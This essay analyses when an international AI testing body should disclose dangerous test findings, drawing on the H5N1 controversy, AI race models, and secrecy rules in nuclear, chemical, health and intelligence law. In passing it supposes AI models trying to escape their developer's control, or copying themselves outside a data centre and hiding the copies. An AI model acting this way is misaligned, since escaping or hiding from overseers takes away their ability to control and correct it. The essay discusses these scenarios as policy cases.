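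Two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) studied this in ferrets, which flu researchers often use in place of people. Ron Fouchier's team, at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, altered H5N1 so that it passed between ferrets through the air. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team, at the University of Wisconsin, combined a surface protein from H5N1 with genes from a different flu virus, H1N1. According to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, this hybrid also spread through the air but did not kill any of the ferrets.

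Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. Before publication, the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee, to review both. *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, 2013) contains the main official statements that followed.

The board unanimously advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and any details that would let someone repeat the experiments. NIH announced this non-binding advice on 20 December 2011. The government also promised to find a way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need.

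In an article published the next month, board members said they had found a risk of harm of "unusually high magnitude". They feared that a person or government could use the papers to make a virus that caused a pandemic deadlier than that of 1918. They still wanted the public to know that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, so that governments could prepare in case it did so naturally. They called their recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences.

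The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012, including the researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full papers and the redacted versions under tight security. They preferred full publication on public health grounds, because laboratories that knew the mutations could look for them in virus samples from nature.

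The group also concluded that redaction would not work in this case. The experiments had used familiar methods, so knowledgeable scientists could work out what was missing. No one had a system for sending the details securely to laboratories in many countries, and creating one would take too long. They still wanted the journals to wait for a review of laboratory safety and a plan for explaining the research to the public.

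The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised papers. It also heard from the researchers and received unpublished information about the virus and a classified security briefing. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), its 18 voting members unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections.

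The majority gave several reasons for the change:

- The mutations in the revised papers did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets.
- New evidence about H5N1 in nature suggested that knowing the mutations would help laboratories to monitor it.
- Withholding the details could damage the international cooperation on which preparation for a pandemic depends.

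To the six dissenters, Fouchier's altered virus appeared as dangerous as the original strain, and they thought the paper would immediately help someone misuse it. They also doubted the benefits, because mutations in the laboratory might not match those in nature and existing monitoring was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

The US Secretary of Health and Human Services accepted the board's recommendations on 20 April, according to the NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*, and both papers appeared later that year. Flu researchers had paused this kind of experiment in January 2012, at first for 60 days. The pause ended up lasting about a year, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH panel supports stronger safeguards for H5N1 research*.

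The reversal does not prove that the board's original advice was wrong, because its members had different information in March. They disagreed most deeply about a technical question, how dangerous Fouchier's virus was. After reading the same paper, twelve experts reached one answer and six reached the opposite. The six were worried about an unlikely event with enormous consequences, so their view would not be shown to be mistaken even if nobody ever misused the paper.

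The Geneva group's objection to redaction is the most useful part of the dispute for AI testing. If testers drew out a dangerous capability with standard tools and ordinary prompts, a skilled reader could probably reconstruct the method from the headline result, so withholding the method would achieve little. A new technique for drawing out capabilities would be worth protecting, but the technical body would need a secure way to share it with selected people, set up before the first such finding.

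### A race between AI developers

Publishing a finding could also cause harm without anyone misusing it, by changing how AI developers compete. If a test shows that one company is slightly ahead, its rivals may neglect safety as they hurry to catch up, although none of them wants a catastrophe.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works safely.

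Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. Teams do not care who wins when *e* is 0, and a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing its own level of safety.

Suppose two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) know each other's capabilities, and one leads by 0.1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team could overtake it by choosing slightly less than 0.4. That team would then have almost a 40% chance of success, whereas losing would be worth nothing to it. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.1, the level at which the other team would gain nothing by overtaking, and this leaves a 90% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.6, the leader could keep its safety at 0.6, and with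 a lead of 1 it could take every precaution.

More generally, if the leader's safety level is *s* and the gap between the teams is Δ, the second team's chance of success if it overtakes is just under *s* − Δ. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to it, where *e* is the level of enmity. These values are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so the leader can be safer when the gap is wide or the enmity is low.

Teams behave differently if each knows only its own capability. A strong team expects to win, so it can be careful, while a weak team takes more risks because it expects to lose otherwise. With two teams, the equilibrium level of safety is *c*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1. A reckless team wins only when its rival is also weak.

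If teams do not even know their own capabilities, they all choose the same level of safety, *s*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε/*n*, because the team has a 1 in *n* chance of winning. These effects balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), again capped at 1.

For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

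| Importance of capability (μ) | Enmity (*e*) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The table shows an exception to the model's well-known claim that more information makes a race more dangerous. Making capabilities public raises the chance of disaster from 33% to 42% for bitter enemies with μ = 2, but lowers it from 56% to 42% for less hostile teams with μ = 1. Only complete ignorance is always at least as safe as the alternatives, and developers are unlikely to stay ignorant of their own work.

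The percentages illustrate the reasoning and are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race that one team wins outright, with equal enmity between all the teams. They also assume that every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking, and that no government or agreement can restrain the teams. The draft agreement is supposed to provide that restraint, so the model is more relevant to competition within the permitted limits, or to when the agreement is starting to fail.

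### How luck changes the result

Another assumption is that the team with the highest score always wins. Research depends partly on luck, so a weaker team sometimes gets there first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, built a similar model with two states and added this possibility. If the states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

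e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718… and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. For a lead of 0.2, the chance of winning is about 60% when *m* is 2 and 98% when *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

In the main simulation, with high enmity, making capabilities public made the race more dangerous than keeping them private when *m* was above about 6, and safer when it was below. When luck matters more, cutting precautions gives less of an advantage. Closely matched states that know their relative capabilities then become much more careful. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly, and the weak ones continue to take large risks.

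Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is low early in research and high near the end, when everyone can see what remains to be done. By this reasoning, publishing who is ahead becomes more dangerous as the race nears its end.

They illustrate the two effects with events from 1957. In October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The United States learned that it was slightly behind, sped up its programme, and launched a satellite four months later. Also in October, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages". The Americans could not check this, assumed that they were far behind, and built missiles quickly. By 1961 they had 40, and discovered that the Soviet Union had only 4.

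These cases show how the model could apply, but they are weak evidence that it is right. The authors chose them to fit the categories of their theory, and the danger from a missile build-up differs from the accident in the model. Still, the missile case suggests a benefit of independent testing, since a credible account of Soviet capabilities might have calmed the Americans when Khrushchev's boasts could not.

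### A rival's lead and a shared danger

Both models imply that the most harmful fact to publish is that two hostile competitors are nearly level. For Emery-Xu and colleagues, this is mainly a problem when a small advantage would decide the race. News of a wide lead is usually reassuring, because the leader can be careful and still stay ahead, and the others have little to gain from recklessness. But Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite a model by Stafford and others in which a wide gap increases the risk if the rivals are very hostile. A government that is far behind might consider attacking the leader.

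The Director-General could not avoid the problem by publishing only wide leads, because rivals would soon take silence to mean that the race was close. Test results are also an imperfect guide to who is ahead, because they measure what an existing system can do, while capability in the models means the ability to build the next one.

Neither model directly covers news of a danger that all the competitors share, because the teams in both already understand the risks. But the mathematics suggests that such news would help. Suppose a state values its own success at 100, a rival's success at 50 and a disaster at 0, so that *e* is 0.5. A test then convinces it that a disaster would be worse, with a value of −100. A rival's success is now only a quarter of the way from victory to disaster, so *e* falls to 0.25. For two teams that know each other's capabilities, with μ at 1, Armstrong and colleagues'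 formula gives a 42% chance of disaster before the test convinces them both and 23% afterwards. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that a greater average loss from disaster never makes the race less safe, whatever the states know about each other.

Many real findings reveal both a danger and which developer is ahead. When Mythos Preview was reported to have completed a simulated attack on a company network, possible victims were warned, but rivals also learned that Anthropic was ahead. A government might want that skill as a weapon, which would make losing the race look worse and increase enmity. A finding that a model had tried to escape its developer's control would tempt governments less, because no government wants a system it cannot control. The Director-General could reduce the harm by describing the danger without naming the developer or giving exact scores, although rivals might still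 guess.

The November version of the draft agreement gives the American and Chinese governments the full results anyway, so publishing them would affect the race more if it persuaded other states or companies to join than if it only influenced those two governments. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67% when capabilities are public, μ = 2 and *e* = 1.

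## Industrial secrets and the law that overrides them

A developer may oppose publication because a finding would help attackers or because competitors could copy its work. These reasons are easy to confuse. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Readers could not tell which details OpenAI was withholding to protect the public and which to protect its business.

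### Dangerous information and valuable information

Information is hazardous if someone could use it to cause harm. It is proprietary if its value to its owner depends on competitors not having it. A piece of information can be both, either or neither:

| | Proprietary | Not proprietary |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazardous** | An unpublished training method that makes models much better at attacking computers | A prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent |
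| **Not hazardous** | The price a developer paid for news articles to train on | The number of volunteers in an uplift trial |

If the prompt leaks, people could die, even though no competitor would have paid for it, whereas a leak of the price of the news articles might only make the developer pay more next time. Commercial secrecy affects public safety only indirectly, by making developers more or less willing to cooperate with testers.

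The distinction also determines who can lift the secrecy. A developer can allow its own industrial secrets to be published, but its permission does not make a dangerous method safe to publish. Industrial secrets tend to lose their value as competitors catch up, whereas a method for misusing an open-weight model could stay dangerous for as long as people have copies of it.

AI developers probably have more information that is both hazardous and proprietary than companies in most other industries do. The draft agreement would ban research into more efficient training methods because those methods would let people build dangerous models with fewer chips. By that reasoning, a developer's best training method is a hazard as well as a commercial asset.

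A bad test result is usually not an industrial secret. If customers learn that a model helps criminals, its developer may lose sales, but competitors don't gain a technique. The developer has a better argument for secrecy until the model goes on sale, because the result shows competitors what the developer is about to sell.

### What developers want to protect

Developers mainly want to protect four kinds of information:

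- **Training methods.** A developer may run hundreds of expensive experiments to find out what works. A competitor that learned the answer could skip them.
- **Data.** The choice and filtering of training material affect how good a model is. A list of sources could also help copyright owners to sue, which is a reason for silence that has nothing to do with competitors.
- **Architecture.** The size and internal design of a model help competitors to copy it and to estimate what it costs to run.
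- **Safeguards.** Competitors might copy the filters that block dangerous requests, but attackers who knew how the filters worked could evade them. These details are therefore often hazardous as well as proprietary.

A headline test result reveals few of a developer's industrial secrets. A thorough test can expose many more, because testers may ask for a version of the model without its safeguards, records of the model's reasoning, or the developer's own test results.

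Developers can argue that testing depends on confidentiality. If they expect testers to publish their secrets, they will refuse to take part or will cooperate as little as possible. Testers will then find fewer dangers, and the public will be less safe. This is a serious argument today because testing is voluntary.

Governments have made a similar argument on behalf of their industries. In 1967, during negotiations on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Japan and several European countries objected to a rule that would subject their civilian nuclear plants to inspection but exempt those of the nuclear powers. They feared that inspections would put their companies at a commercial disadvantage.

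The argument is weaker when testing is compulsory, as it would be under Article XIII of the draft agreement, because a developer could not refuse a test over the publication policy. But capability tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, and the developer often knows best which tools and prompts bring out the model's full ability. It could still withhold that knowledge, stop writing down its own alarming results, or press its government to leave the agreement.

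Suppose, with invented figures, that the technical body would find eight out of ten dangerous capabilities with the developers' full help and five without it. If a policy of publishing everything led developers to withdraw that help, it would have to do enough good in those five cases to make up for the three additional capabilities that testers would miss.

However, protecting industrial secrets would only partly solve this problem. The headline result may do a developer more commercial damage than any technical detail, so a developer that trusted the technical body with its secrets could still be tempted to hide evidence. Discouraging this would require penalties and employees who were free to speak. Article X of Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would protect employees who report violations or other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction, even if they had signed non-disclosure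 agreements. The protection covers reports to the coalition or a member government, but not to the press.

### Secrecy rules for nuclear and chemical inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. Article VII.F of the IAEA's Statute forbids its head and staff from disclosing "any industrial secret or other confidential information" that they learn through their work. The ban is "subject to their responsibilities to the Agency".

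That qualification presumably lets an inspector report a secret to a superior, or the agency's head report it to the Board of Governors, a group of member states. It probably does not let the head tell the public, because Article VII.B puts him under the Board's control. The Statute does not mention danger to the public as a reason for disclosure.

There is a stricter rule in INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for its inspection agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Paragraph 5 requires the agency to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. It then forbids the agency to publish or pass on any information that it obtains through the agreement, with two exceptions:

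- The Board, and staff who need the information for their work, may receive specific details, but only as far as the agency needs this to do its job.
- The agency may publish "summarized information" on the nuclear material under inspection if the Board decides to and the states directly concerned agree.

The model also limits what inspectors collect. They may ask only for the minimum they need, and a state can have them examine especially sensitive designs on its own premises instead of handing over copies. American companies can request this from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A company must give its reasons in full, and the NRC weighs its competitive position against the country's promise to cooperate with the IAEA.

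The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, has more detailed rules. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, information is confidential if the state that supplied it says so. It is also confidential if the OPCW's Director-General judges that unauthorised disclosure could damage that state or the operation of the treaty. The organisation can release information from inspections in three ways:

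1. It may publish general information about how the treaty is working, in line with decisions by its member states.
2. It may publish anything with the express consent of the state concerned.
3. It may release classified information through procedures that the member states have approved, and only in strict conformity with the needs of the treaty.

A company cannot veto publication under these rules, because the consent must come from a state. States also have no general right to keep everything from each other, and the OPCW routinely gives them the declarations they need to check one another's compliance. If an inspection report has to leave the organisation, staff can first put the sensitive parts into a less sensitive form. In 2018 the OPCW issued a full report on a nerve agent attack in England to governments and a summary to the public.

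The OPCW grades hazardous and proprietary information on the same scale. Under its *Confidentiality Supplement* (2008), officials consider how much damage disclosure could do, including to a commercial firm, and what advantage it could give someone else. A valuable manufacturing process and a recipe for a weapon could therefore receive the same classification. A shared classification is sensible for deciding how securely to store information, but it does not help a director decide whether to publish it.

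The draft agreement is looser than either set of rules. Scher and colleagues borrowed the IAEA's language for Article X but left out its ban on publication. Article X(1)'s duty to protect secrets expressly covers only the division that consolidates information, not the whole technical body, though Article XIII(2) requires the body to keep sensitive information secure during tests. The conflict between secrecy and the Director-General's power to publish is therefore narrower than it first appears, but a developer could reasonably want a clearer promise.

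### What the nuclear precedent shows

In defending the power to publish, Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA publishes detailed reports despite Article VII.F. But some kinds of IAEA report have nothing to do with inspections.

Scher and colleagues link to the IAEA's general page of reports. Publishing information is one of the agency's original purposes. Article VIII of its Statute requires it to collect the information its members choose to share and make it available. A report based on such material does not test the secrecy rule, because the members supplied the information for others to use.

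Inspection reports are a better comparison. They go first to the IAEA's Board and, in some cases, to the UN Security Council. When the IAEA (2011) circulated a report on Iran, it explained that only member states could see the report and that the agency could not release it to the public unless the Board decided otherwise.

The Board often lifts the restriction. On 4 June 2026, the head of the IAEA sent the Board *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report on Iran, and the Board made it public six days later. The IAEA lists such reports on its website.

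The June report is detailed. In it, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, when Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear plants. Of this, 440.9 kg was enriched to up to 60%. The agency also described vehicles near a tunnel complex where Iran had stored some of the material, and admitted that it did not know the exact location of one enrichment plant.

These details matter to anyone worried about an Iranian bomb, but they would not help a competitor build a better centrifuge. The agency published evidence about whether a country was keeping its promises without revealing an industrial process. An AI testing body could similarly publish a model's scores without disclosing its developer's training methods.

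Iran thinks the IAEA has published too much. According to IRNA (2014), Iran's state news agency, the government complained that one report contained "numerous confidential technical details". In a letter that the IAEA circulated as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), Iran's ambassador argued that so much detail was not required and conflicted with the secrecy rules. He quoted the consent requirement in paragraph 5, which IAEA officials had accepted as part of Iran's agreement.

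Iran has an obvious interest in less scrutiny, but it has a point about the wording. A list of uranium quantities by enrichment level might count as "summarized information", but a description of traffic outside a particular tunnel fits that term less well. The agency might reply that the Security Council and the Board had asked for such reports, and that the Board may report to the Council when inspectors cannot verify a country's material.

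The ambassador also recalled that Iran had asked for more secrecy in 2005 because of the threat of armed attacks on its nuclear plants. Israel and the United States attacked them twenty years later. So a state may have security reasons to keep a finding secret, even when it contains nothing of commercial value. The attacks do not show that IAEA reports helped the attackers, since both countries have large intelligence services.

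Some inspection reports become public without the Board deciding to release them. According to Press TV (2020), an Iranian state broadcaster, Russia's ambassador to the IAEA complained in December 2020 that yet another confidential report on Iran had leaked as soon as the Board received it. A law blog hosts a copy of *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), the IAEA's annual account of its inspections worldwide, although the report's cover restricts distribution. The technical body would have to expect similar leaks once it had shared a finding with many governments.

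The IAEA also has a reputation for secrecy. In *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say*, McIntosh and Burr pointed out that researchers could read some of its documents in British and American archives while the agency kept its own copies in Vienna closed to them.

The IAEA's record therefore supports only part of the argument by Scher and colleagues. It shows that a body with a strict secrecy rule can tell the public a great deal about alarming findings, but not that the head of such a body can publish alone, or that anyone has published industrial secrets to prevent a disaster.

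### Laws that let safety override secrecy

Other areas of law offer better precedents, because they state when a regulator may disclose a company's confidential information. Four of them are especially relevant:

- **TRIPS**, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. Article 39.3 protects unpublished test data that companies submit to get new medicines and farm chemicals approved.
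- **REACH**, the EU's main law on chemicals. Article 118 normally protects details such as a product's full composition and the exact quantity sold.
- **EU food law.** Article 39 of Regulation 178/2002, which the EU rewrote in 2019, lets companies ask the European Food Safety Authority to keep certain information confidential, such as a manufacturing process.
- **The US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA).** Section 14 protects confidential business information that companies give to the Environmental Protection Agency.

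| Law | When safety overrides secrecy | Power or duty | Notice to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPS, Article 39.3 | Where disclosure is "necessary to protect the public" | Governments may disclose | None specified |
| REACH, Article 118 | Where "urgent action is essential" to protect health, safety or the environment | The agency may disclose | None specified for emergencies |
| EU food law, Article 39(4)(a) | Where "urgent action is essential" to protect health or the environment | The authority may disclose | None specified for emergencies |
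| EU food law, Article 39(4)(b) | Where a scientific conclusion concerns foreseeable effects on health or the environment | The authority must publish | Normally two weeks to respond |
| TSCA, section 14(d)(3) | Where disclosure is "necessary to protect health or the environment" from an unreasonable risk | The agency must disclose | 15 days, or none if serious harm is imminent |

All four laws can apply to harms far less severe than human extinction, such as those from a contaminated food or a toxic solvent. Article XIII(3) of the draft agreement is unusually narrow because it requires a link to human extinction.

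In another respect it is unusually broad, because the Director-General has only to think that disclosure "may be necessary", whereas TRIPS and TSCA require that disclosure be necessary. In a 2000 ruling on Korean beef, the World Trade Organization's appeal judges read "necessary" in a different trade agreement as much closer to "indispensable" than to "making a contribution". By that standard, a regulator who could solve the problem with a private warning would have a weak case for publishing a company's secrets.

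The EU's emergency clauses also require urgency, which suits a poisoning but may not suit AI. A test might show that models will probably be able to help with a biological weapon within two years. Governments would need most of that time to prepare, but a lawyer could argue that the finding wasn't urgent until the danger was close.

The laws would lead to different decisions about the same finding. Suppose testers discover that a model can help criminals shut down hospital equipment, and that the full evidence would reveal part of the developer's training method. A director following the EU's emergency rule could publish the evidence only if hospitals had to act at once. A director following the food authority's rule on conclusions would have to announce the danger even if it were not urgent, but could usually keep the training method confidential.

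Under the TSCA approach, the director would have to publish the evidence if that was necessary to protect people from an unreasonable risk. The developer would normally get 15 days' notice and could ask a court to stop the release, but it would get no notice if serious harm was imminent. Under the draft agreement, the Director-General would have to relate the finding to human extinction, but could then publish everything without telling the developer first.

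The food rule best matches the layers of a finding, because it separates the conclusion about safety from the way a company makes its product. TSCA makes a similar distinction elsewhere in section 14. Health and safety studies generally get no protection as business secrets, but the agency can protect details in them that would reveal how a company makes a chemical. Neither law lets a company claim knowledge of a danger as a business secret, even if the company paid for the study that found it.

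This supports publishing the headline result of an AI test over a developer's objection. It also supports giving the developer notice first, because the developer can point out mistakes or identify a detail that attackers could use. Two weeks' notice would be too long in an emergency, but a law can provide for both ordinary cases and emergencies, as TSCA does.

These laws mainly weigh the public's safety against an owner's commercial interest. They don't settle whether a hazardous detail is safe to publish. Disclosing what is in a toxic product usually helps the people at risk, because doctors can then treat anyone who has swallowed it. But disclosing the method behind an AI test may help attackers more than anyone else. The Director-General might therefore have good reason to keep the method secret even if a developer's objection fails under every one of these laws.

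### Confidentiality in AI law

The EU's AI Act has no emergency clause as explicit as the one in REACH. Article 78 requires the European Commission and national authorities to protect the confidential information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. It also lists public and national security among the interests that confidentiality should protect. Officials may request only the data they strictly need.

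Article 78 allows some exceptions. It leaves intact the authorities' rights and duties concerning "the dissemination of warnings", and it refers to the EU's law on trade secrets, which excuses certain disclosures, such as revealing wrongdoing to protect the public interest. An official could probably rely on these provisions to warn people about a dangerous model, but a rule stating when a warning may include a company's secrets would be clearer.

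Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Stelling and colleagues note that signatories must give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Signatories also send the office reports on their models, but they promise to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks.

Under the code, a summary of a model report has to describe the results of the risk assessment in general terms. The company may leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards if published. A reader who sees only the summary may not know which kind of information is missing.

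California's SB 53 deals with this problem better. A developer may redact the documents it must publish when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction is meant to protect, and keep the full text for five years. If the developer is honest, readers can tell whether it removed information to protect the public or itself.

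SB 53 also requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state. These reports are exempt from California's public records law. Officials may pass them to other parts of the government, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security.

New York's RAISE Act allows developers to redact the safety documents they publish to protect trade secrets or public safety. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

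In both states the developer is the first to decide what to remove, although it has an obvious interest in calling an embarrassing passage a trade secret. California's attorney general can seek penalties if a developer breaks the rules, but SB 53 does not expressly let any official publish a redacted passage, even when the public urgently needs it.

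## Criteria for the decision to publish

Even where the law allows a company's secrets to be disclosed for safety reasons, an official still has to decide whether to publish a particular finding. Other institutions that hold dangerous information have more detailed criteria than the draft agreement, and their rules raise several questions that its drafters left open.

### The clause, word by word

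Under paragraph 3 of *Article XIII*, the technical body "may share" details of a finding if its head "deems" that doing so "may be necessary" to "reduce" the risk of "human extinction". Small changes to the quoted words would lead to different decisions about the same finding.

Suppose testers find that a model can copy itself onto computers outside its data centre and hide the copies. The Director-General expects that privately warning the developer and governments will be enough, but she sees a 10% chance that only public pressure would make the developer withdraw the model. She would rather not publish, because the developer has been helpful.

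"May share" gives her the power to publish but also lets her stay silent. If the clause read "shall share", she would have to publish, because she already accepts that publication may be necessary. A duty with such a low threshold would make her publish almost every grave finding, including details that attackers could use. Turning the power into a duty would therefore also require a higher threshold.

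**"Deems"** means that the clause depends on her own opinion. Suppose she publishes, and the developer then proves that she misread a log and the copies never left the test network. She has still complied with the clause, because she honestly believed that publication was necessary. If the clause applied only where publication "is" necessary, she would have broken it. If the wording were "reasonably believes", her compliance would depend on whether she should have checked the log.

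**"May be necessary"** means that a 10% chance that publication is necessary is enough. If the wording were "is necessary", she could not publish, since a private warning will probably work. "Is likely to be necessary" would also rule out publication at 10%, but would permit it at 60%. The reason for the weaker wording is that nobody can correct a mistake that ends in extinction. Scher and colleagues think governments should not accept even a 10% chance of extinction.

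**"Human extinction"** excludes lesser disasters. If the hidden copies could shut down hospitals and kill thousands of people but could not threaten all of humanity, she could not use the clause, although she could if it referred to "mass loss of life". This exclusion is large, because Scher and colleagues, who drafted the clause, write that humanity could probably survive large cyberattacks and new biological weapons made with AI.

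"Reduce" presumably refers to the overall effect, so a Director-General who thought publication would help attackers more than defenders could not rely on the clause. The "or" in "Parties or the public" means that the same test applies to a confidential message to governments as to a press conference, and that she does not have to tell governments before she tells the public.

The November text uses stricter language elsewhere. Article XII lets states take "protective actions", such as sabotage or airstrikes, against an illegal AI project. The state must have "credible evidence", its actions must be "necessary and proportionate", and it must publish its reasons. Publishing a test result is much less drastic than an airstrike, but requiring the Director-General to have credible evidence and give reasons would add little burden.

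### When the WHO may release what a state told it

Under the International Health Regulations, states must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing an outbreak that might become an international emergency. A government that fears for its trade and tourism may be reluctant to report, and would be more reluctant if WHO published everything it learned. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the rules that address this problem and marks the latest changes. According to WHO, the amended text has been current since 19 September 2025.

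Article 11 obliges the organization to send other states, in confidence, the information they need to respond to a health risk. But it must generally hold back what a state has reported about an outbreak on its own territory until one of these conditions applies:

- The WHO's Director-General has declared an international emergency.
- The organization has confirmed that the disease is spreading between countries.
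- There is evidence that control measures will probably fail, or that the state lacks the means to carry them out.
- The movement of people or goods calls for international controls immediately.

The organization has to consult the state before it releases the information, but does not need its consent.

The conditions for telling the public are stricter than those for telling other states. Once other states have the information, the organization "may" also publish it, but only if other information about the event is already public and people need an authoritative, independent account. It can therefore use a state's confidential report to correct a rumour, but not to announce an event the public doesn't know about. Emergency declarations are an exception, because the organization makes them public.

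This last rule would work badly for AI testing. An outbreak soon becomes visible in hospitals, and local journalists may report it before the WHO does. A dangerous capability may leave no public trace until somebody uses it, so a rule that required other information to be public first would keep the most important findings secret. The four conditions for telling other states are a better model, particularly the one about control measures. A similar rule for AI might apply when a developer cannot or will not fix a model.

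The 2024 amendments also changed "may" to "should" in Article 10. When a state refuses the organization's help in assessing an outbreak, the organization should now tell other states what it knows, if the size of the risk justifies this. "Should" is weaker than "shall", but an official who keeps quiet would need a reason. States negotiated this change, which suggests that they might also accept a stronger expectation of disclosure in an AI treaty.

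Article 12 lists what the WHO's Director-General must consider before declaring an emergency. The list includes:

- information from the affected state;
- expert advice;
- the scientific evidence;
- the risks to health, of international spread, and of disruption to traffic.

If the state disagrees, the two sides have 48 hours to reach a consensus before the matter goes to an expert committee under a formal procedure.

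The amendments created a higher category, the "pandemic emergency". To qualify, a disease must, among other things, be overwhelming health systems in several countries or be at "high risk" of doing so. "High risk" would be a useful alternative to "may be necessary", because it requires more than a bare possibility but lets officials act before the harm occurs.

### The American duty to warn

*Duty to Warn*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) in force since July 2015, applies when a US intelligence agency has "credible and specific" information about an impending threat of killing, serious injury or kidnapping. The agency must warn the intended victim or whoever is responsible for protecting them. The target can also be a business, a building or another location.

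The duty to warn covers foreigners as well as Americans, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a "Duty to Warn" Endangered Persons* (2015) called remarkable. Congress has since referred to the directive in *Title 50* of the United States Code, in calling for prompt warnings about Iranian plots against people in the United States. The directive was still on ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, in April 2026.

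An agency can waive the duty, and the directive gives six examples of acceptable reasons. Two concern people whom the agencies might not want to protect, such as terrorists and participants in an armed conflict. The other four are more relevant to AI:

- The victim already knows about the specific threat.
- A warning would unduly endanger American staff, sources, methods or operations.
- A warning would do the same to a foreign government that supplied the information.
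- There is no reasonable way to warn the victim.

If officials are unsure whether the information meets the threshold and no reason for a waiver applies, they should give the warning. One senior officer confirms that the information is credible and specific, and a different one decides on any waiver. Separating these decisions makes it harder for someone who dislikes a warning to dismiss the evidence for it. If the agency decides not to warn, it must record its reasons.

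The warning gives little detail. Where possible, staff write a "tear line", an unclassified passage that they can give the victim without revealing how the agency knows about the threat. This is similar to publishing the main result of an AI test while withholding the method. If the threat is too imminent for consultation, an agency can warn the victim immediately and notify its colleagues within five days.

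The threshold would exclude most AI findings. A test may show that a model could help criminals attack hospitals, but not which criminals, which hospital or when. Such a finding can be credible, but the threat is neither specific nor impending in the directive's sense. A technical body that copied the wording would probably publish only after it had evidence of a planned attack.

The preference for warning when in doubt also depends on the audience being small. A mistaken warning to one person usually causes some worry and expense, while a mistaken announcement to the whole world could help thousands of attackers. The directive is also weaker than the word "duty" suggests, because victims cannot enforce it in court.

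### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

American agencies also discover software flaws that the software's maker does not know about. They can tell the maker, who can then repair the flaw for everyone, or keep the flaw secret and use it to spy on enemies. According to a 2017 White House statement, agencies submit newly discovered flaws that are not yet public to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process ("equities" here means interests), in which officials from several agencies weigh the two options. If they choose secrecy, it is supposed to be temporary.

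The government published a charter for the process the same month. It lists the considerations under four headings:

1. **Defence.** Officials consider how widely people use the product, how much damage an attack could do, and how likely others are to find the flaw. They also ask whether the maker will produce a repair and whether enough users will install it to outweigh what attackers learn from it.
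2. **Intelligence and law enforcement.** A flaw may be valuable for spying or catching criminals, and officials ask whether they could get the same results in another way.
3. **Business.** Disclosure could damage the government's relations with companies.
4. **Other countries.** It could also damage relations with foreign governments.

The charter allows compromises, such as telling people how to protect themselves without describing the flaw. Officials must also reconsider, every year, each decision to keep a flaw secret. The same rule would be sensible for AI findings, since a repair may become available or attackers may discover the method.

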